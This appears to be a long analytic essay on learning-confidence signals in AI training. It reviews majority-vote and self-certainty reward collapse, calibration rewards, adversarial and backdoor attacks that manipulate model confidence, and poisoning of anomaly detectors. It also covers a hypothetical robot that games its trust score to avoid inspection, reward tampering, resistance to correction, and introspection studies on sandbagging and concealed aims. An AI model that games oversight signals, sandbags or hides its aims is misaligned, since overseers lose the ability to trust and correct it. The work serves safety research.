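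The five rewards failed in different ways. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly. Sequence probability led to very short responses because every extra token lowers the product. At a probability of 0.9 per token, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred. Negative entropy and average log-probability led to repetition instead, because averaging over length removes the advantage of short responses but rewards padding. Adding 400 perfectly predictable repeated tokens to a 100-token response with an average entropy of 0.5 lowers the average to 0.1.

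He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Of the other three, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The researchers also trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and two unrelated problems changed from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly. Sharpening can therefore spread from one problem to another, but this test doesn't establish how often it helps, because both problems were already known to benefit.

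He and colleagues also use the collapse to compare models. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1 percent. Reward accuracy is the share of responses for which the majority vote gives the same reward as the correct answer would, so by that point nearly every response agrees with the majority and is wrong. With settings that speed up the collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The measurement used 5.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training. Computing reward accuracy requires correct answers, although He and colleagues say that the measurement needs none.

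### Why small datasets are safer

Training was stable when the dataset was small. When He et al. trained for 600 steps on datasets of 32 to 16,384 problems, runs with 512 or more problems collapsed, but those with 32 or 128 didn't. Test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled problems it is about to answer, also stayed stable on 40 competition problems, and accuracy improved.

A "stable" run can still leave the model with wrong answers. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on every problem, and the reward was still rising towards its maximum. Yet accuracy improved on two other sets of problems. The model's confidence was therefore misleading about the training problems and did not indicate the improvement elsewhere.

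He et al. suggest that training on a small dataset changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting policy as the one trained on 32. But a twofold difference doesn't explain why only one of the runs collapsed.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on parameters that problems share. Each problem in Ding's model has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the log-odds of "yes" are

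z = u + λv

Here u belongs to one problem, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model, v could be a general preference for one answer or one format. Training samples three answers at a time and rewards the majority. If the probability of "yes" is p, the average push towards "yes" is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose half the problems lean towards "yes" with p = 0.62 and half towards "no" with p = 0.38. The pushes cancel, so v stays where it is. Now suppose chance moves v slightly, so that the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.41. The pushes are then 0.068 and −0.044, so v moves further towards "yes". If the problems had started at 0.90 and 0.10, the same shift in log-odds would have produced pushes of about 0.067 and −0.076, which would move v back. A shared bias therefore grows when the agent is undecided, with probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79, and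 shrinks when it is more confident.

The number of problems matters because each problem's own parameter changes only when that problem comes up, while the shared parameter changes at every step. With more problems, each one takes longer to become confident, and the shared bias has more time to grow. Ding's simulations put the critical number of problems at about

N = 2.6 / (λ² · ln(0.096/F))

where F is the initial push on a "yes" problem and 0.096 is the largest value F can take. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.62, F is about 0.058 and the formula gives roughly 510 problems. In the simulations, half the runs collapsed at 536. Doubling λ reduces the number to about a quarter. The figure is close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw a collapse, but this is a coincidence of the chosen λ, since nobody has measured the corresponding coupling in their model.

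In the simulations that collapsed, every problem ended with the same answer. The reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 percent to 50 percent, which is chance. Confidence had become high on each problem, so an engineer who checked them one by one would have seen nothing wrong.

Ding tested the mechanism on a small neural network that compares two sums of three digits. A version built to cancel any shared preference did not collapse until Ding put a shared bias back in. In the ordinary version, collapse was more common when there were more training problems and when the network started out less confident. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse, although Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

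Predicting collapse was harder. Ding's best prediction from the initial network ranked the runs well by risk, but was right about as often as predicting collapse every time. One confident network seemed at no risk, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried rewarding the network for using both answers equally often. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on an arbitrary rule that happened to split the answers evenly. A warning system that checked only for repeated answers would have missed this failure.

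### Self-certainty and accuracy move apart

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, studied Intuitor, a method that uses average self-certainty as its only reward. In all three models they tested, accuracy on the training problems rose at first and later fell. For Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on the MATH validation problems fell from 73.4 percent to zero. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0 between steps 20 and 40, and accuracy also fell to zero.

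The validation set had nearly 5,000 problems, so even a model that gave the same number every time would occasionally be right. An accuracy of zero therefore suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers. Other Intuitor runs in the same paper did much better (one peaked at 69.7 percent and ended at 62.7), so the size of the fall depends on the set-up.

One response shows that a model can become more confident and still make a careless mistake. Asked to find the divisors of 284, the model calculated that 284/2 = 142 but left 142 off its list, even though it checked the divisors repeatedly. Its average self-certainty on this problem was 101.6 at the final checkpoint, where it made the mistake, up from 93.7 at its best checkpoint.

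Lu and colleagues also construct a small example in which accuracy must rise and then collapse. A model begins its response with one of three tokens:

- B is wrong, has a probability of 0.80, and leads to the lowest self-certainty.
- C is right, has a probability of 0.19, and leads to moderate self-certainty.
- W is wrong, has a probability of 0.01, and leads to the highest self-certainty.

Training first moves probability from B to the two more confident options. C initially gains more because it starts well ahead of W, and its probability peaks at 0.52. W then overtakes it, and the probability of a correct response falls towards zero. Self-certainty rises throughout the decline, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training.

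The three-token example also limits the claim by He and colleagues that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution. Their theorem covers majority voting, and they acknowledge that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. In the example, the winner is an answer the model initially gave 1 percent of the time, so training on self-certainty can promote a rare answer as well as strengthen a common one.

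Lu and colleagues' own method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), makes the reward harder to earn. Only responses of at least 550 tokens are eligible. SIF sorts each response's tokens from most to least self-certain and averages their self-certainty in ten groups of 100. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight groups. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses to the same problem. SIF skips problems on which every eligible response earns the same reward.

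SIF kept much more of its accuracy than Intuitor did. In the comparison where Intuitor fell from 69.7 to 62.7 percent, SIF peaked at 73.4 percent and ended at 72.7. Discarding responses at random did not have the same effect. When Lu and colleagues randomly removed 10, 20 or 40 percent of Intuitor's responses in separate runs, final accuracy was 0, 3.1 and 15.1 percent, respectively. Rewarding only the two most certain responses to each problem gave a peak of 75.9 percent but a final accuracy of 6.1 percent.

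Across 12 benchmarks, SIF's final models averaged 26.2, 39.2 and 45.3 percent, while Intuitor's best checkpoints averaged 24.9, 34.5 and 43.5. SIF scored higher even though Lu and colleagues gave Intuitor an advantage by using correct answers to choose its checkpoints. SIF also did better than training on correct answers for two of the three models. But the main training runs lasted only 115 steps, and the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000. SIF slows the decline over a short run, but the evidence doesn't show that it prevents collapse in a long one.

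### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train confidence against known answers. The model gives an answer and states a probability q that it is correct. Write c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the squared gap between the two:

(q − c)²

Lower scores are better, so a training reward uses the negative of this score. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected score is

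p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a confidence of 1 and 0.25 for a confidence of 0.5.

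Squaring the gap between stated confidence and the outcome removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a model that is right 70% of the time would have an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so it would learn to overstate its confidence. An intrinsic reward for high confidence has a worse flaw, since it rewards certainty however often the answer is wrong.

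The Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. In the earlier example of a robot that makes 100 updates, the constant signal of 0.7 scores 0.21, while the signal that reads 0.52 or 0.51 scores a worse 0.24. If the second signal were trained to give 1 and 0 instead, and kept its perfect separation, it would score 0.

A reward based only on the Brier score would invite a different trick. A model that deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 0 would get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues avoid this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by also rewarding correctness:

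reward = c − (q − c)²

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, and one with a 20 percent chance gets 0.04. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest model's expected reward would be negative for any answer with less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. The model could get 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

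Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse, while their reward improved it without reducing accuracy. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions the model had not trained on. Confidence can therefore remain informative as a training target when the reward compares it with something outside the model.

The comparison is only as reliable as the outside record. If a household robot learnt to predict its sensor readings under a Brier score, it would become well calibrated about those readings, including the false ones in the shower. The method also trains the robot's confidence in individual answers rather than in its learning. To train learning confidence in the same way, an engineer would have to record the robot's confidence before each update, test its behaviour before and after on tasks with trustworthy results, and score the confidence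 against the outcome. Testing each update would take much more work than checking one answer, and chance variation in the tests could hide small changes.

### Acting on a signal without training it

Trust variables in reinforcement learning differ from intrinsic rewards because the agent is not rewarded for raising them. Meta-trust, for example, scales the learning rate, but it gives a household robot no incentive to seek out rooms that make its errors steady. There is therefore no direct counterpart to the runaway sharpening in majority-vote training, where rewarding confidence produces more of it.

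Acting on a trust variable can still change what it means. Experience trust gives a low weight to experiences from states where the policy keeps changing, which reduces the updates from those states, so the policy may change less there. The states then look steadier, and their weights may rise again even if the rewards are as false as before. This feedback counteracts low trust, whereas sharpening reinforces high trust, but it also means that trust can rise without any improvement in learning.

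Designers can also turn a trust variable into a training target by accident. In the Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework, a separate statistical model sets the trust weights. If a designer made that model part of the network and trained it to reduce the weighted loss, the learner could lower that loss by giving low weight to every difficult experience.

Using confidence to filter responses falls between reading the signal and training on it. In SIF, the responses that passed the filter were 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the full set, so self-certainty helped to choose better training material. Lu and colleagues also kept Intuitor's reward but discarded responses with a self-certainty above 56. Final accuracy rose from 62.7 to 64.3 percent, while peak accuracy fell slightly. The model was still rewarded for raising its self-certainty on the remaining responses.

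Training on a confidence signal can damage a model even if the signal is never recomputed. He et al. sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, calculated the majority-vote rewards once, and made 1,024 updates with those fixed rewards. Agreement reached 100 percent, and accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. Someone could therefore confirm that a confidence signal is informative and still ruin the model by training hard on a saved copy of it.

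The most useful lesson from these experiments for trust variables that nobody trains is that confidence can stop predicting correctness. Majority-vote rewards worked as well as training on correct answers at first, but became misleading later in the same run. An engineer who finds that meta-trust predicts good learning in the first week needs to check again after the robot has changed, using results that the robot doesn't supply.

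She also optimises the signal if she trains twenty robots and deploys the one with the highest trust, even though none of the robots optimised it themselves. That robot may have learnt best, or it may have settled most steadily on the wrong behaviour, like the robot with inverted rewards that learnt to do nothing. The more robots she trains, the more likely it is that at least one has high trust for the wrong reason.

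## Who or what can manipulate the signal

An engineer who deploys the robot with the highest trust may pick a bad one by accident, or because someone manipulated the signal to make her pick it. To manipulate the signal is to change it without a matching change in the quality of learning, or to harm the learning without changing the signal. If a vandal corrupts a household robot's rewards and its trust falls, the signal has worked. He has manipulated it if he lowers trust while the robot learns as well as before, or ruins the learning while trust stays high.

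Someone could raise the confidence signal to let bad learning continue, or lower it to stop good learning, which may be all a saboteur wants. That person might control the system's inputs during use, its training data, or its rewards. The learner itself could also manipulate the signal if it gains from looking trustworthy.

### Attacks through the input

The clearest demonstration of manipulation concerns confidence in single answers. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on models that answer questions about images. Some developers pass such a model's answers through a confidence gate, which accepts the confident ones and sends the rest to a person. The researchers altered only the image, by at most 8 steps per colour value on a scale from 0 to 255. They tried to lower the model's confidence in correct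 answers and raise it in wrong ones, and kept an altered image only if the model still gave exactly the same answer.

The researchers tested seven ways of reading confidence from inside the model, including token probabilities and small classifiers trained on its activations. They used four models and three sets of questions, for twelve combinations. On unaltered images, the median AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers was between 0.72 and 0.83. On altered images, it was 0.09 or lower in every combination, so wrong answers almost always received higher confidence than correct ones. For one of the classifiers, an average of 62 percent of the effect remained when the researchers also kept the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens close to the original.

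An attacker needs to know which answers are correct to do this much damage. An attack without that knowledge treated confident answers as correct and unconfident ones as wrong. It was tested on only two of the seven measures, where it lowered the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46. A drop of about this size is expected, because completely reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 gives 0.2. Both values are still below chance, so the gate would tend to prefer wrong answers.

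The researchers then simulated a gate that accepted 10 percent of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the gate accept 84.8 percent of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When they aimed the attack directly at the gate, the answers it accepted were less accurate than the full set in all twelve combinations, so the operator would have done better without a gate.

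The attacker must know the model's parameters, control the image and compute a separate alteration for each image. Alterations made for one model had little effect on another, and strong image compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move the signal by between a quarter and two thirds. Confidence was also harder to reverse for long answers. On two of the four models, the trained classifiers kept an AUROC of about 0.6 under attack, although token probabilities failed on all four.

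Training the classifiers to resist the attack made them less informative on ordinary images. In one combination, the strongest training lowered the AUROC on ordinary images from 0.865 to 0.629 and raised it under attack from 0.061 to 0.385, which is still below chance. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not retrain the models themselves, so a better defence may exist.

They also tested a verifier, a separately trained model that sees the question, image and answer and judges whether the answer is correct. Its average AUROC depended on how much access the attacker had to it:

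| What the attacker can use | Verifier's AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (no attack) | 0.655 |
| Only the answering model | 0.571 |
| The verifier's decisions | 0.601 |
| The verifier's scores | 0.480 |
| The verifier's parameters | 0.287 |

On images altered to fool only the answering model, that model's own confidence had an AUROC near 0.05, so the verifier helped a great deal. An attacker who saw only the verifier's decisions gained no clear advantage. An attacker who saw its scores could push its performance below chance, although its judgments were hard to flip where it had originally been very certain. Engineers who use a second model as a check should therefore keep that model's scores and parameters private.

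An attacker might manipulate experience trust the same way, because its descriptors come from a policy's action probabilities. An altered camera image can change these probabilities without changing the preferred action. But the descriptors cover 50 updates, so the attacker would probably have to alter many images over a long period.

Confidence stated in words is easier to attack because the attacker needs only the model's responses. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, asked language models for an answer and how confident they were in it, as a percentage. They reworded the questions, introduced typing errors, or added words to the instructions. Average confidence fell by up to 30 percent, and most of the defences they tried didn't help or made the problem worse. An attacker who added such words to a system's standing instructions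 could lower its stated confidence on every later question, including those from other users.

These attacks often changed the answers too, and in the worst case they changed every answer that had been correct. Confidence ought to fall when an answer changes from right to wrong, so only part of the drop counts as manipulation. Obadinma and Zhu tried only to lower confidence, so their results don't show that an outsider can make a model sound sure of a wrong answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and newer models may respond differently.

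### A backdoor that changes only uncertainty

Someone who controls training can manipulate the signal through a backdoor, a behaviour they train into the model and later activate with a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, fine-tuned four open-weight language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When a question contained the trigger, training pushed the probabilities of all the options towards equal values but kept the original answer the most probable.

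Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.95 and five others 0.01 each. The entropy of this prediction is 0.28. If the trigger changes the probabilities to 0.170 for the first option and 0.166 for each of the others, the entropy rises to 1.79, almost the maximum for six options. The model still gives the same answer, but anyone who reads its probabilities will think it is guessing.

With a short phrase as the trigger, the attack succeeded on all the test questions for three models and on 97.2 percent for the fourth. On medical questions, it succeeded only 57.2 percent of the time for one model, Mistral-7B. Zeng and colleagues counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, so the rates near 100 percent indicate a consistent effect but don't measure its size. Even a meaningless change to a question might raise uncertainty about half of the time, so 57.2 percent is weak evidence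 that the backdoor worked for Mistral-7B on medical questions.

The trigger in these experiments raised uncertainty, so it could make people reject good answers. An attacker could presumably make a model look certain instead, because the training method accepts other target distributions. But the attacker would have to run the fine-tuning, since the method changes the training objective as well as the data. The risk is greatest for people who download a model that a stranger has fine-tuned.

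Later attacks did not require changing the training. Obadinma and Zhu changed only a model's input text, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues changed only the input image. The idea of changing a model's confidence without changing its prediction predates all of these studies, and researchers had applied it to image classifiers by 2021.

### Moving a trust variable through the rewards

An outsider who inverts every reward from the start of training can ruin what a robot learns without changing VPES. An outsider can also change VPES with little effect on learning. Zhang and colleagues write in the self-doubt paper that VPES depends only on the agent's internal predictions, but each TD error also contains the observed reward. If the outsider alternately adds 2 to one reward and subtracts 2 from the next, the variance of the TD errors rises by about 4. The changes cancel out, so as long as they are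 unrelated to the robot's actions, the same behaviour still earns the most reward on average.

This lets him stall a robot that is learning well. At the published rates, meta-trust falls over time if VPES is above its average in more than two of every seven updates, however small the excess. Suppose the robot is making steady progress and the outsider disturbs three updates in every seven. Over those seven updates, trust changes by

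4 × 0.02 − 3 × 0.05 = −0.07

Trust falls from 1 to 0 in about 100 updates. If low trust slows learning, the robot learns little from rewards that are mostly true.

Zhang and colleagues suggest their method for vehicles that learn to drive in a convoy. When communication delays or deliberate interference disturb the rewards, each vehicle would reduce its updates and so avoid spreading errors through the group. This may protect against false data, but it also lets anyone who can cause interference decide when the vehicles stop learning.

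Less frequent disturbances can have the opposite effect, raising the robot's learning confidence while making its experience worse. Suppose a robot's VPES varies slightly around 1, and the outsider disturbs every seventh update so strongly that VPES jumps to 8. The average rises to about 2, so VPES is below average in all six undisturbed updates. Trust gains 0.12 from these six and loses 0.05 from the disturbed one. It climbs from 0.5 to 1 in about 50 updates, whereas without the disturbances it would have drifted downwards. A jump to 800 would have the same effect on trust.

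This calculation follows the published pseudocode, which computes each VPES from one update's data. The paper's formula instead uses a window of several recent updates. With a long enough window, one disturbance would raise several VPES values in a row and lower trust, so the outsider would have to space the disturbances further apart.

High trust could also make a later attack worse, because the fail-safe cap applies only while trust is below a threshold. Depending on how the program converts trust into a learning rate, an outsider might first raise trust and then send false rewards while the robot takes large learning steps.

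Experience trust is vulnerable in a different way because it weights each experience relative to the others. In the earlier example, where two equally common clusters of experiences have policy drift centred on 0.02 and 0.06, an experience with a drift of 0.06 gets a weight below 0.001. Suppose the robot also works in a garage, where an outsider makes the rewards so erratic that the policy drift there rises to 0.20. If the garage supplies a third of all experiences, the best split into two clusters separates the garage experiences from all the others. The experience with a drift of 0.06 then belongs to the steadier cluster and gets a weight close to 1, although its drift hasn't changed.

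### Changing the standard slowly

Security researchers studied a related problem in programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reports that attackers could substantially improve their chances of evading one such detector by feeding it chosen traffic during training, so that it learned to treat some of their behaviour as normal.

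Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly this can happen. Their detector stores the mean of past data and flags any new point that is more than a certain radius away. The attacker sends points that lie just inside the radius, in the direction of the attack he wants to hide. The detector accepts each point and moves its mean slightly towards it. If the detector starts with n points and remembers everything, then after i attack points its mean has moved by at most

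ln(1 + i/n)

radii. If it always gives a new point the weight 1/n, so that old data fade, the mean moves by i/n radii.

With n = 100, moving the mean by five radii takes at least 14,700 attack points against a detector that keeps all its data, but only 500 against one that discards old data. However, the detector that keeps everything adapts slowly when normal traffic changes. Kloft and Laskov also examined other rules for discarding old data, including one that replaced the stored point most similar to the new one, but none prevented the attacker from making steady progress.

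Limiting how much of the data the attacker supplies works better. Suppose he supplies a share ν and the rest is honest data centred on the original mean. Once the mean has moved by D radii, each attack point pulls it one radius further out, while honest points pull it back by D radii on average. The two balance when

ν = (1 − ν)D, or D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 10 percent of the data can move the detector's mean by only 0.11 radii on average, however long he continues. He needs half of the data to move it by a full radius. This assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest points, but a detector whose mean has moved may reject some of them, and an operator who sees the extra false alarms can stop the detector from learning.

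The moving average in the self-doubt method discounts old data in the same way, since it gives every new VPES a fixed weight. But the method has no radius within which a change is acceptable. If VPES rose perfectly smoothly, it would always be slightly above its lagging average, so trust would fall at every update, however slow the rise.

Fluctuations in real VPES values can hide a slow rise. Suppose each new value has a weight of 0.01 in the running average, and an outsider makes VPES rise by a thousandth of its usual standard deviation per update. The average lags behind VPES by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so VPES is below the average 46 percent of the time instead of 50. Trust then falls by an average of 0.018 per update, compared with 0.015 for an undisturbed robot. After 10,000 updates, the disturbed robot's VPES has risen by ten standard deviations, but trust has followed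 almost the same course in both robots. An engineer could detect the rise by comparing VPES with a fixed record from a period when she had checked the robot's work.

### When the learner gains from high trust

The learner might also have a reason to manipulate its own signal. Suppose the engineer stops inspecting the household robot once its trust reaches 0.9. Inspections take time, so the robot earns a reward of 1 per hour with them and 1.2 without them. It could spend ten hours in a room where its predictions are very steady, earning nothing, until its trust reaches 0.9. Over 100 hours, this plan earns 90 × 1.2 = 108, while ordinary work earns 100. A robot that looks more than 60 hours ahead therefore gains from raising its trust, even though it gets no reward for trust itself.

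*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses an extreme case in which very capable agents have a "delusion box", which lets them replace their own observations with anything they like. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to show itself the highest reward. An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses it, to make them perfectly predictable. This predicting agent is the closest to a robot that benefits from steady prediction errors. Only an agent that seeks new knowledge about its environment has no use for the box, because the box shows it only what it put there.

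The box changes an agent's observations, but an agent might also change the program that evaluates them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) discusses both possibilities. The robot could raise its trust variable by overwriting the stored number or by choosing experiences that increase it. Protecting the robot's memory would prevent the overwriting, but the robot could still raise the number by spending ten hours in the steady room.

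They also consider agents that judge future plans by their current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing from replacing the function, though it may have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Similarly, the robot could be made to plan as if its trust, and the freedom that depends on it, will stay the same whatever it does. It would then leave the extra reward of 8 out of its calculation. But it might still spend time in steady rooms for other reasons, so its trust could be misleading even if the robot had no incentive to raise it.

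For a learner to manipulate its own trust deliberately, three conditions must hold:

1. Its actions can change the signal.
2. It represents the signal well enough to predict how its actions will change it.
3. It plans ahead and takes into account what a higher signal would bring.

Meta-trust and experience trust meet only the condition about actions. A robot's movements determine which TD errors it collects and in which states its policy keeps changing. But in the published experiments, trust is not an input to the policy, the rewards do not depend on it, and PPO does not plan. Even if high trust brought more reward, the benefit would usually come too late to matter. Raising meta-trust from 0.5 to 1 takes at least 25 updates, which is more than 50,000 steps at a common setting of 2,048 steps per update. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward only 1,000 steps away is discounted to about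 0.00004 of its value.

The agent that Wen and colleagues built comes closer, because it uses trust when it plans and can raise its trust in a place by going there often. But higher trust doesn't give it any extra freedom.

A learner can also pick up the habit of raising its trust without planning to. If a designer rewarded the robot soon after each rise in trust, reinforcement learning would strengthen whatever the robot had just been doing. The robot would not need to represent trust, just as a language model doesn't need to understand self-certainty for training to inflate it.

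Deliberate manipulation is more plausible for language models that act as agents, because they can read about how their training works and take it into account when they plan. In experiments, some language models behaved differently when they had information about their training, in ways that can affect what they learn. Such a model could meet all three conditions if it could influence its learning confidence and an engineer gave it more freedom whenever that confidence was high.

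## Whether a system's reports about its learning can be believed

A language model that gained from looking trustworthy could tell the engineer that its training was going well, without needing to raise its learning confidence. A model with nothing to gain may also mislead her, because its training text contains many human descriptions of learning and self-doubt, so it can produce a fluent account of its progress whatever is happening inside it.

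### Three conditions on a report

A report is worth more than the engineer's own observations only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is accurate. The system really is in the state it describes.
2. The state causes the report. If the state had been different, the report would have been different as well.
3. It tells her more than an outside observer could infer from the system's behaviour.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to say so, not because it examined its own architecture. A household robot could report on its learning in the same way. Suppose it says "My training is going well" every Friday, and this is true nine weeks out of ten. The report is usually right, but it doesn't help anyone identify the bad week because the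 robot says the same thing every time.

An accurate report with the right cause may still add no information. If the robot concludes from its own record of broken plates that its training is going badly, an engineer with the same record learns nothing new from the report, though it may save her time. Lindsey doesn't count such inferences as introspection. He also requires a model to register its state before describing it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that word has become likely, without first registering its state.

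Even a report that meets every condition is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. A robot whose sensor is stuck at 1 can reach a meta-trust of 1. Its report of high trust would describe its internal state correctly, even though the robot is learning nothing useful.

### Describing a behaviour that nobody named

The experiments closest to learning itself test whether a model can report what training has changed in it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour without ever describing the behaviour. They trained one model on choices that favoured the riskier option and another on computer code with security flaws. When they questioned the models afterwards, the first described itself as inclined to take risks, and the second described its code as insecure.

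The researchers also gave some models a backdoor, so that they took risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. As a control, they trained other models on the same triggers without linking them to risk. The models with a backdoor were more likely than the controls to say that their behaviour depended on some unusual feature of the prompt, even when the trigger was absent. The control was needed because odd phrases in the training data might alone have led a model to say this. But the models usually could not name the trigger when asked, and the trigger is what an engineer would most want to know.

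Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments with open-weight models and looked for the mechanism. They fine-tuned each model by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the rest of the model unchanged. With the smallest possible adapter in a single layer, the models described their new behaviour correctly in 100 percent of answers about risk and 85 percent of answers about insecure code. For a game where the model tries to make someone say a secret word, they did so in 66 percent of answers with one word and 56 percent with another.

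They then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations (the values it computes as it processes text). The best vectors produced the right self-descriptions about as often as the adapters did. This suggests that the model can describe itself correctly without recalling its training or observing its own choices. A constant push towards risk could make it both choose gambles and describe itself as risk-seeking.

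The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and a vector from one experiment produced correct self-descriptions in only 10 to 22 percent of answers in the other. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for each context and have no unified awareness of themselves. If so, the learned behaviour causes the report, but the models may have no general ability to report whether their learning is going well. A model may describe itself as reckless because people often describe themselves that way, but a learning rate that is too high matches no familiar kind of person, and these experiments give no reason to expect a model to report it.

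### Training a model to report what it learnt

Developers can also train models to make such reports. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one language model, each with a known behaviour such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one adapter across many of the copies, so that each copy would describe its own behaviour when the adapter was attached. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

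The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained to deny them. An investigating program identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool. The program made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right, so a single guess would have been less reliable.

In another test, researchers trained a model to exploit a reward model's errors and to conceal this aim. The model reported 2 of its 52 known habits without the adapter and 16 with it. It never reported that it was pursuing high scores from the reward model, which was the purpose behind all 52 habits. An engineer deciding whether to stop its training would need that explanation more than a longer list of habits.

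The adapter also reported behaviours that weren't there, usually ones from its own training. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. With the adapter, these models reported sandbagging in 33.0 percent of responses, but models with other hidden behaviours also did so in 15.8 percent. If one model in twenty sandbags, a single report of sandbagging raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 5 to only about 10 percent. Asking many times would help, since the engineer could compare the rates, but two sandbagging models are too few for her to choose a reliable threshold.

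The choice of training examples also affected the reports. When the researchers added many models with harmless behaviours to the adapter's training, the rate of correct reports of misaligned behaviour fell from 40.5 to 25.6 percent in one comparison. They suspect that the harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour. A model's reports about itself through an adapter therefore depend partly on what the adapter's designers expected to find.

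In most of these tests, somebody had planted the behaviour deliberately, but engineers often worry more about side effects, which nobody has listed in advance. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website. They gave each model and its original version safety-test prompts in 13 categories, and a language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. For example, if the average score for cybercrime rose from 1.4 to 2.1, fine-tuning had made the model riskier in that category, with a shift of 0.7. They then trained adapters to report these shifts.

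The adapters could also report shifts in models and categories they were not trained on. A new design, which processes the original model's activations separately from the changes made by fine-tuning, did better on average than the earlier adapter. Yoshida and colleagues swapped activations between runs to see which ones affected the answer, and found that the new design also relied more on those changes. This is some evidence that what the model learnt causes the report.

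It is less clear whether the model itself is doing the reporting. Researchers trained the adapter on results they had measured, so its output may be as much an outside measurement of the model as the model's own account. Shenoy and colleagues reply that very small adapters already work fairly well, which suggests that the information was already in the model and easy to reach. They do not claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense. Either way, the adapters' reports describe what training has already done to a model, and an engineer who asks about learning confidence also wants to know whether the next updates will be reliable.

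### Injecting a concept and asking about it

The most direct way to find out whether a state causes a report is to change the state. Lindsey did this at Anthropic with a method called concept injection:

1. He recorded a model's activations when it received the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust".
2. He subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference served as a vector for the concept.
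3. He told the model that he could inject thoughts into it and would do so in some trials.
4. He added the vector to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, and named the right concept. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases where the model infers the injection from having already written the word. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent.

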